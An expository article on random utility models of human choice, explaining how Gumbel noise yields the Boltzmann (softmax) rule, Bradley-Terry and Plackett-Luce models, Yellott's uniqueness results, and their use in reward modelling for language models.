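# Gumbel noise as a model of human choice: when the Boltzmann rule is justified and how to test it

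## What does it mean to model a choice as utility plus noise?

A random utility model describes mathematically how people choose between options. Each option has a fixed value to the person, called its utility. Random noise raises or lowers that value at the moment of choice, and the person picks the option whose value is then highest. Economists use these models to forecast how commuters travel, and AI developers use them to turn people's comparisons of chatbot answers into a numerical score. Both groups usually assume that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve from the statistics of extreme events, because this gives a short formula for the choice probabilities. The formula is known as the Boltzmann rule, softmax or multinomial logit.

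For example, in *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked paid online participants to pick the most positive word from a list. With "happy" and "sad", the answer is obvious. On other lists every word was gloomy, and participants had to pick the least gloomy one. On one of these screens, the right answer was "bad".

People don't always give the same answer to the same list of words. The simplest model of this task can't explain this because it has no noise: each word has one positivity score, and everyone picks the top word. Different people judge the same thing differently. In a photo collection that the same researchers used, each landscape has a spread of scores between 1 and 10 from an online photography community. One person's judgments also vary. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone based *A Law of Comparative Judgment* on the fact that an observer judges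 the same pair of things differently on different occasions. People even make mistakes on easy questions. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues dropped anyone who missed a check question such as "happy" against "sad", and 83 of 101 participants remained for the word-picking task after all their quality checks. Some of the others were probably not paying attention, but a model of real answers has to cover inattention too.

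If ninety-nine people prefer "happy" to "healthy" and one prefers "healthy", no assignment of scores in a noiseless model can account for all hundred answers. The noiseless model also discards information, because it would infer only an order from either a 99-to-1 split or a 55-to-45 split, though the first surely reflects a wider gap in utility. With noise, the model can use the split to measure that gap. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, give this link between utility and frequency of choice as the main assumption of choice modelling.

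### Scores, residuals and the Boltzmann rule

In a random utility model, option i has a total U(i), made up of a fixed utility u(i) and a random term e(i):

U(i) = u(i) + e(i)

The person chooses the option i with the highest total u(i) + e(i), where u(i) is the option's utility and e(i) is its noise. The probability of choosing i is therefore the probability that u(i) + e(i) exceeds u(j) + e(j) for every other option j. In the standard version, each option's noise is a separate draw from one common distribution. Only differences in utility matter, because adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change which total is highest.

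The model so far leaves open where the utilities come from. A linear score model ties them to features of the item: a score is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, plus noise. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues take their features from word2vec, a standard method that turns a word into a list of 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Their formula is

score(i) = a × (θ · x(i)) + b + δ(i)

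Here x(i) is the list of numbers for word i, θ is the list of weights that separates positive words from negative ones, and δ(i) is the noise. The constants a and b stretch and shift the result to fit the rating scale. The researchers found a roughly linear relation of this kind for the sentiment of words, the beauty of landscape photographs and the ages of faces.

A residual is an observed score minus the score that the fitted model predicts:

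residual(i) = score(i) − (a × (θ · x(i)) + b)

If the model predicts 1.4 for a word and a rater gives it 2.0, the residual is 0.6. Part of this may be judgement noise, which would change if the same rater or another one scored the word again. The rest is item misfit, a fixed error caused by something about the word that the features leave out. Averaging over many raters reduces the judgement noise but not the misfit. Only judgement noise can make a person pick a different word when given the same choice again.

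The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each choice directly:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/s) / (sum of exp(u(j)/s) over all options j on the list)

The number s is the noise scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "happy" has utility 3, "healthy" 2, "table" 0 and "scary" −2. With s = 1, people choose "happy" 70% of the time, "healthy" 26%, "table" 3.5% and "scary" 0.5%. Doubling s flattens these to 52%, 32%, 12% and 4%. Cutting s to a quarter puts 98% on "happy", and as s shrinks towards zero the model approaches the noiseless one. The rule is named after Boltzmann because physicists use the same formula for the states of a system at a given temperature, and 1/s is called its inverse temperature.

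At s = 1 the odds of "happy" over "healthy" are about 2.7 to 1, and they stay there if "table" and "scary" disappear from the list. That property is Luce's choice axiom: the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are on offer. With just two options the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring the first is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(1) − u(2))/s))

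or 73% for "happy" against "healthy". The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to rankings. The person picks a top word by the Boltzmann rule, then picks again from the words that remain, and so on down the list. In the example the full order "happy", "healthy", "table", "scary" has a probability of 0.70 × 0.87 × 0.88, about 54%.

### The two Gumbel distributions

If the noise terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution of the right orientation, the Boltzmann rule follows exactly. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues say they chose the Gumbel distribution for that reason.

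The distribution comes from the study of extremes, such as the highest level a river reaches each year. When many independent quantities of a common sort (normal or exponential, say) compete, the largest of them tends towards a Gumbel-Max distribution, whose cumulative distribution function (CDF), the probability that a value is at most x, is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/s))

The smallest of many such quantities tends towards the mirror image, Gumbel-Min:

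F(x) = 1 − exp(−exp((x − m)/s))

In both, m is the location of the curve's peak and s sets the spread. Statisticians also call the Gumbel distribution the type I extreme-value distribution. Older psychology papers call it the "double exponential", a name some authors use for a different curve.

| | Gumbel-Max | Normal | Gumbel-Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | m | m | m |
| Median | m + 0.37s | m | m − 0.37s |
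| Mean | m + 0.58s | m | m − 0.58s |
| Standard deviation | πs/√6, about 1.28s | a free parameter | πs/√6, about 1.28s |
| Skewness | about +1.14 | 0 | about −1.14 |
| Chance of landing more than 2 standard deviations above the mean | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Chance of landing more than 2 standard deviations below the mean | 0.07% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

Compared with a normal curve of the same mean and standard deviation, Gumbel-Max peaks a little further left, drops steeply on the left side and slopes gradually on the right. Values more than three standard deviations above the mean occur about 1.2% of the time, roughly nine times as often as under a normal curve, while values that far below the mean practically never occur. In the word task, this would mean that a word occasionally seems far more positive to a person than it usually does, but hardly ever far more negative. Gumbel-Min is the mirror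 image of Gumbel-Max. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use Gumbel-Max when the instruction is to pick the highest-scoring item and Gumbel-Min when it is to pick the lowest.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen sets off a fluctuating process in the observer, who prefers whichever specimen happens to register higher. Because nobody can inspect the psychological scale, he defined it as the spacing of the items that makes the fluctuations normal. He asked researchers to check whether normal noise left the smallest gaps between predicted and observed choices, or whether a triangular or other shape did better, and thought that demonstrating this would be "perhaps the most fundamental discovery" in psychological measurement. The simplest version of his theory, Case V, assumes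 independent noise of equal spread on every item, which makes it the random utility model above with normal noise instead of Gumbel noise.

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, started instead from observable choice probabilities. His 1959 axiom places a condition on them and assumes no hidden noise. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) recounts that Luce printed a table showing that his axiom and Thurstone's Case V make almost identical predictions for choices between two options. Luce recognized that this happens because his axiom matches a Thurstone model in which the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic curve, which looks very much like a normal one. He could not say which distribution the separate noise terms must have, or whether any distribution would reproduce the axiom for choices among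 more than two options.

Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found a distribution that does both, the Gumbel-Max. Luce and Patrick Suppes reported the result in 1965 and conjectured that no other "reasonably well behaved" distribution would work. Yellott took up the conjecture twelve years later. Yellott also points out that if Thurstone had chosen this distribution in 1927, he would in effect have discovered the choice axiom. Thurstone was unlikely to think of it, since the distribution became prominent in statistics only in 1928, when Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published their work on the limits of maxima.

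The economist Daniel McFadden brought the model into econometrics with a 1974 paper on what he called conditional logit. He has written in Access Magazine that he drew on work by Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak while looking for a practical way to estimate how each option's costs and features affect people's choices. One early use was predicting demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened. McFadden shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) that the psychologists treated choice itself as random, whereas McFadden treats each person's choice as fully determined and uses the noise to represent whatever the analyst does not know about the person and the options. The formulas do not show this difference in meaning.

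Both readings lead to the same Boltzmann rule, but they differ on what the Gumbel noise describes. Thurstone would expect a commuter asked the same question twice under identical conditions to change their answer now and then, because the noise is variation within one person. On McFadden's reading, the commuter should answer the same way both times, since the noise describes how unrecorded tastes vary across a population. Evidence for one reading is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

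### Present uses

The largest current use is probably in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score, and tune the language model to produce answers that score well. This score is called the reward, and it corresponds to utility in choice theory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the basis of the most common training objective, which is to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible given the reward model's scores.

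Many papers write down only the logistic curve and leave the noise implicit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) make it explicit in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In their model, each annotator has a private utility for each answer, an independent Gumbel term is added to each utility, and the annotator prefers the answer with the higher total. They justify Gumbel noise on the grounds that it is the usual model of discrete choice, and they report no measurements of annotators' noise.

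Their paper also gives an example in which changing the noise cannot fix the problem of assigning one set of utilities to people who want different things. Suppose that annotators as a group prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability two thirds. Under Bradley-Terry with s = 1, each preference requires a reward gap of log 2. The gaps around the circle must sum to zero because they begin and end at the same answer, but these sum to 3 log 2. With the same noise distribution for every answer, whatever that distribution is, a preference probability above one half requires a positive gap, and three positive gaps cannot sum to zero.

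Other recent work relaxes the assumption in different ways. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps Gumbel noise but lets its scale vary by prompt, so the same reward gap can produce near-unanimity on one prompt and a nearly even split on another. We can infer only the ratio of the gap to the scale from pairwise choices, not either value separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) starts from standard Gumbel noise and also presents a Thurstone-style alternative, in which the noise is normal and each answer has its own variance.

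The word task comes from another line of work, active learning, in which an algorithm selects the questions expected to be most informative. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues wanted to learn which words are positive from as few human answers as possible, and used Plackett-Luce to extract information from whole rankings. Reaching 75% accuracy took about 1,300 positive-or-negative labels, about 500 picks from lists of four words, or fewer than 200 rankings of four words. Ranking four words takes a person about 17 seconds, compared with 4 for a label, so the reduction in time is smaller than the reduction in questions. Choosing questions by information per second still cut learning time by more than 57%. The response times came from real participants, but the answers were simulated by drawing each word's score from a normal distribution with that word's listed mean and variance. The algorithm therefore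 learned quickly even though it assumed Gumbel noise and the simulated answers had normal noise.

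## How does Gumbel noise produce the Boltzmann rule?

Suppose a person chooses between three options, A, B and C, with utilities 0, ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 4 (about 1.39), and the noise scale s is 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, each option has a weight

w(i) = exp(u(i)/s)

and its probability is its share of the total weight. The weights here are 1, 2 and 4, so the person picks A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. The random utility model looks quite different. The person adds a separate Gumbel-Max draw to each utility and picks the highest total. Yet C still wins exactly 4/7 of the time.

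### The proof by integration

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives the standard proof for s = 1, and the same steps work for any scale s. We can set the location m of the noise to zero, because adding the same constant to every noise term doesn't change which total is highest.

Suppose C's total happens to be t. C wins if the totals of A and B are both below t. A's total is u(A) + e(A), so it falls below t when e(A) is less than t − u(A). The Gumbel-Max CDF gives the probability of that:

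F(t − u(A)) = exp(−exp(−(t − u(A))/s)) = exp(−w(A) × exp(−t/s))

If t is 2, this comes to 87% for A and 76% for B. The noise terms are independent, so the chance that both fall short is the product, 67%. Multiplying the two expressions adds the weights:

exp(−(w(A) + w(B)) × exp(−t/s))

C's total varies too, so the next step is to average over every value it could take. The probability density of C's total at t is

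(w(C)/s) × exp(−t/s) × exp(−w(C) × exp(−t/s))

Multiplying this by the chance that A and B fall short brings all three weights together in the last exponent. Writing W for the total weight, P(C) is the integral over all t of

(w(C)/s) × exp(−t/s) × exp(−W × exp(−t/s))

Now substitute z = exp(−t/s), which runs from infinity down to zero as t rises. The change of variable absorbs the factor exp(−t/s)/s and leaves

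P(C) = w(C) × ∫ exp(−Wz) dz, from 0 to infinity, = w(C)/W

which is the Boltzmann rule. More options only add more weights to W.

The derivation uses each assumption at a particular step. Because utility and noise add, the curve for A's total is the noise curve shifted by u(A), and this shift becomes the multiplier w(A). Independence allows us to multiply the chances that A and B each fall short. If a good mood raised A and B together, the chance that both fall short would no longer be 87% × 76%. Equal scales put the same factor exp(−t/s) next to every weight, so the weights can be summed. If A's noise had scale 1 and B's had scale 2, the exponent would contain both exp(−t) and exp(−t/2), which don't combine. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, note that the choice probabilities have no closed formula in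 that case. The Gumbel shape turns a product of CDFs into a sum of weights inside a single exponential. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that with normal noise, no comparable formula holds and Luce's choice axiom fails.

The same algebra gives the distribution of the highest total. All three totals are below t with probability exp(−W × exp(−t/s)), which is the CDF of a Gumbel-Max distribution with its peak at s × ln W. In the example, the peak is at ln 7, or 1.95, and the mean is 2.52. C's total averages 1.96. If the noise reflects real enjoyment, a person who picks the highest total each time gains 0.56 more on average than one who always picks C.

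Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, uses this property for a shorter proof. To find C's chances, he replaces A and B with a single rival, the better of the two, so the proof only has to deal with a choice between two options. The rival's total follows a Gumbel-Max curve with its peak at ln 3, so it has weight 3, and C beats it with probability 4/(4 + 3).

### Two options and the logistic curve

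For two options the Boltzmann rule is the Bradley-Terry model, whose logistic curve turns the difference u(1) − u(2) into the chance of preferring option 1. The person prefers option 1 exactly when e(2) − e(1) is less than that difference. The same curve is therefore the CDF of the difference between the two noise terms:

P(e(2) − e(1) ≤ x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/s))

The difference between the two Gumbel noise terms follows a logistic distribution. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) notes that the two terms must have the same scale for this to hold. Dong and colleagues use this result to derive Bradley-Terry preferences between chatbot answers from Gumbel noise in their annotators.

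Each Gumbel curve is lopsided, but the difference between the two noise terms has a symmetric distribution because swapping the options only changes its sign. The difference has a standard deviation of πs/√3, about 1.81s, compared with 1.28s for each noise term. In the example, people prefer C to B with probability 2/3, B to A also with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 4/5.

### A race between clocks

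Huijben and colleagues also explain the result without the integral, using the example of a poster session at a scientific meeting. On average, 8 students and 2 professors arrive per hour, independently and at random times. The first person to arrive is therefore a student with probability 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. The wait for the first arrival from each group follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that no student has arrived after t hours is exp(−8t).

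Suppose A, B and C each have an alarm clock that rings at a random time. Each clock's rate equals its option's weight, so the rates are 1, 2 and 4 per hour. The person takes the option whose clock rings first. By the same reasoning as with the students, that option is C with probability 4/7.

To connect the clocks to Gumbel noise, let T(i) be the time at which clock i rings, and turn it into a score, −s × ln T(i). Earlier rings get higher scores, so the first clock to ring has the highest score. A clock with rate w(i) runs w(i) times as fast as one with rate 1, so T(i) = E(i)/w(i), where E(i) is an exponential waiting time with rate 1. The score is then

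−s × ln T(i) = s × ln w(i) − s × ln E(i) = u(i) + s × (−ln E(i))

The term −ln E(i) is at most x exactly when E(i) is at least exp(−x), which has probability exp(−exp(−x)). This is the Gumbel-Max CDF with location 0 and scale 1. The score is therefore a utility plus Gumbel noise of scale s, and picking the option with the highest score is the same as picking the option whose clock rings first.

The clocks also explain why the size of the winning total is independent of which option won. Huijben and colleagues describe another way to simulate the poster session, by letting people arrive at 10 per hour and then making each arrival a student with probability 80%. The time of the first arrival then doesn't depend on whether that person is a student. Similarly, the winning total averages 2.52 whether A or C wins. A's average is this high despite its much lower utility because A wins only when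 its noise is unusually high.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses the clocks to compare sets of chatbot answers. The time of the first ring in a set is also exponentially distributed, with a rate equal to the set's total weight. A and B have a total weight of 3 and C has a weight of 4, so the better of A and B beats C with probability 3/7, regardless of how the 3 is split between A and B.

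Programmers use the argument in reverse to draw randomly from a softmax, a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each option, they take a random number R between 0 and 1, compute −ln(−ln R) and add the option's utility. They then keep the option with the highest total. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) keeps the k highest totals, which gives a sample of k different options.

### From one choice to a ranking

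The exponential distribution is memoryless. If B's clock hasn't rung after ten minutes, the remaining wait has the same distribution as the wait at the start. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) states that, as a consequence, subtracting the first ring time from all the others leaves their distributions unchanged. Second place is therefore decided by a new race between the clocks that haven't rung yet.

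In the example, C comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats A with probability 2/3, and A comes last. The ranking C, B, A has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 0.381. In general,

P(ranking) = the product, over all positions, of w(item in that position) / (total weight of the items not yet ranked)

This is the Plackett-Luce model. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim, 2023) proves its formula by integrating over the ring times, starting with the last clock. If B rings at time t, A rings later with probability exp(−t), which has the same effect as adding A's rate of 1 to B's rate of 2. Integrating over B's time then adds the combined rate of 3 to C's rate of 4. The result is (4 × 2 × 1)/(7 × 3 × 1), again 8/21.

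Halving s squares every weight, so the weights become 1, 4 and 16. The probabilities of picking A, B and C change to 0.048, 0.190 and 0.762, and the rankings become more predictable:

| Ranking | Probability with s = 1 | Probability with s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.381 | 0.610 |
| B, C, A | 0.229 | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.190 | 0.152 |
| A, C, B | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| B, A, C | 0.057 | 0.011 |
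| A, B, C | 0.048 | 0.010 |

With s = 1, the probabilities of the three rankings that put C above A add up to 0.8, the same as the probability of preferring C to A when B isn't on offer. The two match because B's clock has no effect on whether A's or C's rings first.

Under Plackett-Luce, the chances of winning determine the chances of every other finishing position. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a group of successful horse-racing bettors uses the formula to estimate each horse's chance of coming second from the amounts the public bets on each horse, which are a good guide to the chances of winning.

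The proof covers two ways a person might rank options, which produce the same probabilities when the noise is Gumbel. The person might form a single total for each option and sort the totals, or pick a favourite and then judge the remaining options with new noise.

Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that if each pairwise question gets new noise, someone who prefers a brownie to fruitcake and fruitcake to ice cream need not prefer the brownie to ice cream. In the example, if a person compares C with B, B with A and C with A, with new noise each time, the probability that the answers form a cycle is 8/45, about 18%. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so an analyst who splits rankings into pairs and treats the pairs as independent uses the wrong probabilities.

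### Picking the lowest

When people pick the lowest score and the noise is Gumbel-Min, we can reuse the whole argument by reversing every sign. The lowest value of u(i) + e(i) belongs to the same option as the highest value of −u(i) − e(i), and −e(i) follows a Gumbel-Max distribution. The choice probabilities are therefore a softmax of the negative utilities:

P(i) = exp(−u(i)/s) / (sum of exp(−u(j)/s) over all options j)

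Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use this formula when they ask for the lowest-scoring word. In the example, the weights become 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so the person picks A as the lowest with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. The sign of the noise has to be reversed too, because picking the lowest total under Gumbel-Max noise follows a different formula.

The proof by integration also works here. Every other total must be above the lowest item's, so we multiply the chances of exceeding t, which are 1 − F, instead of the chances of falling below it. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses this method to model people who rank items by repeatedly discarding the worst. Its noise follows the Gompertz distribution, which is a Gumbel-Min distribution cut off below zero.

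### What choices leave undetermined

Only differences in utility matter, so utilities of 10, 10.69 and 11.39 would produce the same choices as 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The average of the noise doesn't affect choices either. *Analysis of the Formation of the Structure of Social Networks* (2020) shifts its Gumbel noise down by 0.58 to give it a mean of zero, and the ranking probabilities stay the same.

Analysts usually remove this ambiguity with a convention, such as making the utilities sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) adds that one such convention is enough only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. If people compared words only with words and photographs only with photographs, we could raise every word's utility by the same amount without changing any choice probability.

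The noise scale has a similar problem, because halving s has the same effect as doubling all the utilities. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which simulated labellers judge a pair correctly 90% of the time, and doubling the noise scale lowers this to 75%. As s grows without limit, the probability of each of the three options approaches 1/3, whatever their utilities.

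For the linear score model, the utility of an item is a × (θ · x(i)) + b. The constant b cancels, leaving

P(i) = exp((a/s) × (θ · x(i))) / (sum of exp((a/s) × (θ · x(j))) over all options j)

The slope a and the noise scale s appear in the choice probabilities only as the ratio a/s. Someone with a = 4 and s = 2 perceives differences twice as large as someone with a = 2 and s = 1, but also has twice as much noise. Both choose with the same probabilities, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them. Even the ratio has a definite value only because Martín-Urcelay and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1. Otherwise we could double θ and halve a without changing the probabilities.

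*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) handles the same ambiguity by requiring the weights in a person's reward to add up to one. The noise scale then has a definite value, but only relative to that convention. Bierlaire describes the more common practice of setting the scale to 1 and estimating the coefficients. He cautions that the scale still exists even though we can't identify it, and that it matters when someone applies the model in a new setting. For example, coefficients estimated from attentive people will make more careless people's choices look too predictable. Gallo (2009), in *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction*, compares the problem to measuring temperature. Physicists measure an object's temperature by comparing it with another system whose state they already know, but nobody has a comparable reference person.

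Ratings can separate a from s because a rating scale has fixed units. The slope of the ratings against θ · x(i) gives a. The spread of the residuals gives s, once we remove item misfit and assume that people's ratings are as noisy as their choices. The ratio a/s then predicts how consistent those people's choices should be.

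## Could other noise give the same choices, and does its direction matter?

Gumbel-Max noise produces the Boltzmann rule, but if people only ever choose between two options, other kinds of noise give exactly the same probabilities. If they also choose among three, only Gumbel-Max noise does, provided that each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. Yellott proved both results in a 1977 paper.

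### Choices between two options

Noise affects a choice between two options only through the difference between their noise terms. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that, with independent noise of one common shape, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when this difference follows a logistic distribution. We therefore need to know which noise distributions have logistic differences.

Gumbel-Min noise, which is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, gives the same choice probabilities when there are only two options. Reversing the sign of both noise terms turns e(2) − e(1) into e(1) − e(2), which has the same distribution because the logistic curve is symmetric. For options A, B and C with weights 1, 2 and 4, both kinds of noise therefore give the same probabilities for a choice between any two of them.

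Yellott uses a 1964 result by R. G. Laha to show that some distributions other than Gumbel-Max and Gumbel-Min also have logistic differences. Laha's example takes at least a page to write down, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. That is a reason to find it implausible, but pairwise choices could never rule it out.

Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent random terms is normal, both terms must be normal. So only normal noise can reproduce all the pairwise predictions of Thurstone's Case V, as Thurstone had apparently assumed in 1927.

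Pairwise choices may even fit a model with no competing scores. In 1969, Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and that a level of excitation fluctuates from moment to moment. If the level exceeds only one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it exceeds both, the chooser picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the process starts again. For pairs, this matches a random utility model with exponential noise. According to Yellott, Dawkins's pairwise data fitted the threshold model, the choice axiom and Case V very well.

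With three options, the threshold model predicts that the worst option's chances don't depend on how good the middle one is. The worst option can win only when the excitation exceeds all three thresholds, and then it wins a third of the time. In any random utility model of the kind Yellott studied, by contrast, improving the middle option makes the worst one less likely to be chosen. An experimenter who offered only pairs would not see this difference.

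The same limit applies when developers train reward models on comparisons of two chatbot answers. If a logistic curve fits those comparisons well, that is evidence that the difference between the noise terms for the two answers is logistic, but not that the annotators' noise is Gumbel.

### Choices among three options

A wins against B and C only if e(B) − e(A) and e(C) − e(A) are both small enough. Both differences contain A's noise, so we can learn something about its shape from how they vary together. If A's noise has a long right tail, it sometimes makes both differences very low at once but rarely makes both very high. With pairs, we see only one difference at a time, and any skew in the noise cancels.

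Yellott's proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function c(t) of a noise term e is the average of exp(i × t × e), where i is the square root of −1. For each t it is a complex number, which has a size and an angle, and together these determine the whole distribution. The characteristic function of a sum of independent terms is the product of the separate ones. For the difference between two noise terms, this gives

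c(t) × c(−t) = |c(t)|²

The angles cancel and only the sizes remain, so two distributions with the same sizes give the same pairwise choices even if their angles differ. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, compares this to X-ray crystallography, where the measurements also lose the angles.

With three options, the choice probabilities depend on the two differences jointly, and their joint characteristic function is

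c(r) × c(t) × c(−r − t)

Now suppose that some other noise, with characteristic function g, gives the same choices. We can stretch or shrink it until it also gives the same pairwise differences at the same utilities. The product above must then be the same for g as for c, for every r and t. Let h(t) = g(t)/c(t). Because the pairs match, h always has size 1, and h(−t) = 1/h(t). Matching the triples then requires

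h(r) × h(t) = h(r + t)

The only continuous solutions are h(t) = exp(i × b × t) for some constant b, and multiplying a characteristic function by this shifts the distribution by b. The other noise can therefore differ from the original only by a shift and a change of scale, so it is Gumbel-Max if the original is.

The proof divides by c(t), so c(t) must never be zero, and for Gumbel noise it never is. Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, shows that this condition matters for some other noise. He constructs two distributions with rapidly oscillating densities, one symmetric and one not, that no experiment with three options can distinguish. His 1980 paper adds that similar pairs exist for any number of options, and that only experiments with more options can tell them apart.

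Rankings are no better than choices at distinguishing noise distributions, even though three options have six possible rankings and only three possible winners. The Yellott paper on rankings proves that if two models of this kind agree on the choices from every subset of the options, they also agree on every ranking. Asking for rankings may still be a faster way to collect the data.

Yellott's uniqueness theorem rules out an exact match between the choice probabilities of Gumbel-Max and those of any other noise, but it doesn't limit how close the match can be. Other noise may still give choices that are very hard to distinguish from the Boltzmann rule in a real experiment.

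### Noise that all the options share

The theorem also needs the noise terms to be independent. Suppose a good mood raises the totals of A, B and C by the same amount. This shift can't change which total is highest, so its size could follow any distribution without affecting choices. Yellott concludes that without independence, the noise can't be identified from choices.

The totals can even be correlated when each one separately follows a Gumbel curve. De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, study such a case, which they credit to David Strauss. The joint CDF of the totals is

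exp(−(sum of w(i) × exp(−α × x(i)) over all options i)^(1/α))

where x(i) is the value that option i's total must not exceed. When α is 1, the totals are independent, and a higher α makes them more strongly correlated. The person chooses option i with probability w(i) divided by the total weight, whatever α is. Asking for the best and the worst option together doesn't reveal the correlation either. Mathematically, the totals behave like independent Gumbel totals with a smaller noise scale plus a random shift that every option shares.

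A shift common to all options can show up in ratings even though it doesn't affect choices. If a person's mood follows a normal distribution from day to day and shifts all their ratings by the same amount, the residuals will combine normal and Gumbel noise. A test could then reject the Gumbel distribution for someone whose choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The residuals would also overstate the noise that affects choices.

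### Coffee, tea and milk

Yellott's theorem takes the Boltzmann probabilities as given, but Yellott also looked for a simpler principle that could have led Thurstone to the Gumbel distribution. He imagined offering someone a choice of one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then offering them a choice of one from ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. The chance that they take coffee should be the same both times.

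He calls this invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set. It follows from Luce's choice axiom, since ten copies of everything multiply every drink's weight by ten. It doesn't imply the axiom by itself, but among random utility models with independent noise of one common shape, only Gumbel-Max noise satisfies it for any number of copies.

To see why, suppose there are k cups of coffee, each with its own noise. The person will take coffee if the best cup of coffee beats the best of everything else. The noise on the best cup is the largest of k draws, and its CDF is F(x) multiplied by itself k times. The choices stay the same for all utilities only if this new noise is equivalent to the old noise. By the uniqueness results it must then have the same shape, and the pairwise choices also fix its spread. The best of k draws can therefore differ from a single draw only by a shift:

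F(x)^k = F(x − shift)

Fisher and Tippett used this equation in their work on maxima, and its solution is the Gumbel-Max distribution. The shift, s × ln k, is the same for coffee, tea and milk, so it doesn't affect the choice.

With normal noise, the choice probabilities change when every option is duplicated. Suppose that coffee's utility is one standard deviation of the noise higher than tea's. A person with normal noise picks coffee 76% of the time when there is one cup of each, but about 95% of the time when there are a hundred of each. The best of a hundred normal draws varies less than half as much as a single draw, so the noise is less likely to outweigh the gap in utility. With Gumbel-Max noise of the same standard deviation, the person picks coffee 78% of the time in both cases. If the noise has an upper limit, a person offered enough cups of each picks the better drink almost every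 time.

*Generation of discrete random variables in scalable frameworks* (2016) derives the Gumbel distribution in a similar way. It considers families of random scores, where each score has a weight and the highest of several scores belongs to the same family, with a weight equal to the sum of theirs. If each score is a fixed part plus noise from one common distribution, the noise must be Gumbel and the fixed part must be the logarithm of the weight, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

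The drinks argument depends on each identical cup having its own noise. If the noise comes from how much the person fancies coffee today, every cup of coffee gets the same noise. Extra cups then don't affect the choice between drinks under any distribution, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Gumbel. It is more convincing when people form a separate impression of each item, as they might when looking quickly along a crowded shelf.

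### Gumbel-Max against Gumbel-Min

Since Gumbel-Max is the only noise that gives the Boltzmann rule for three options, Gumbel-Min must give something else when people pick the highest total. The alarm clocks from the previous section make the difference easy to calculate. With s = 1, Gumbel-Max noise is −ln E(i), where E(i) is an exponential waiting time with rate 1, and the first clock to ring wins. Gumbel-Min noise is +ln E(i), so the total is

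u(i) + ln E(i) = ln(w(i) × E(i))

The quantity w(i) × E(i) is the ring time of a clock with rate 1/w(i). A person with Gumbel-Min noise who wants the highest total therefore chooses the option whose clock rings last. The rates for A, B and C are now 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

C rings last if A rings first and then B, with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or if B rings first and then A, with probability 2/7 × 4/5. These probabilities add up to 0.610, compared with 4/7, or 0.571, under Gumbel-Max.

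De Palma and Kilani give a formula that leads to the same answer. It starts from 1 and subtracts the chance that C falls below A, which is 1/5, and the chance that C falls below B, which is 1/3. This counts the cases where C falls below both twice, so we add their probability of 1/7 back:

P(C is highest) = 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7 = 0.610

| Option | Weight | Chosen as highest under Gumbel-Max | Chosen as highest under Gumbel-Min |
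|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.143 | 0.105 |
| B | 2 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| C | 4 | 0.571 | 0.610 |

Gumbel-Max noise sometimes makes a poor option such as A seem very good, which helps A win. Under Gumbel-Min noise, large upward errors are rare and large downward errors are common. The downward errors seldom help A much, because both of its rivals would have to get one at the same time.

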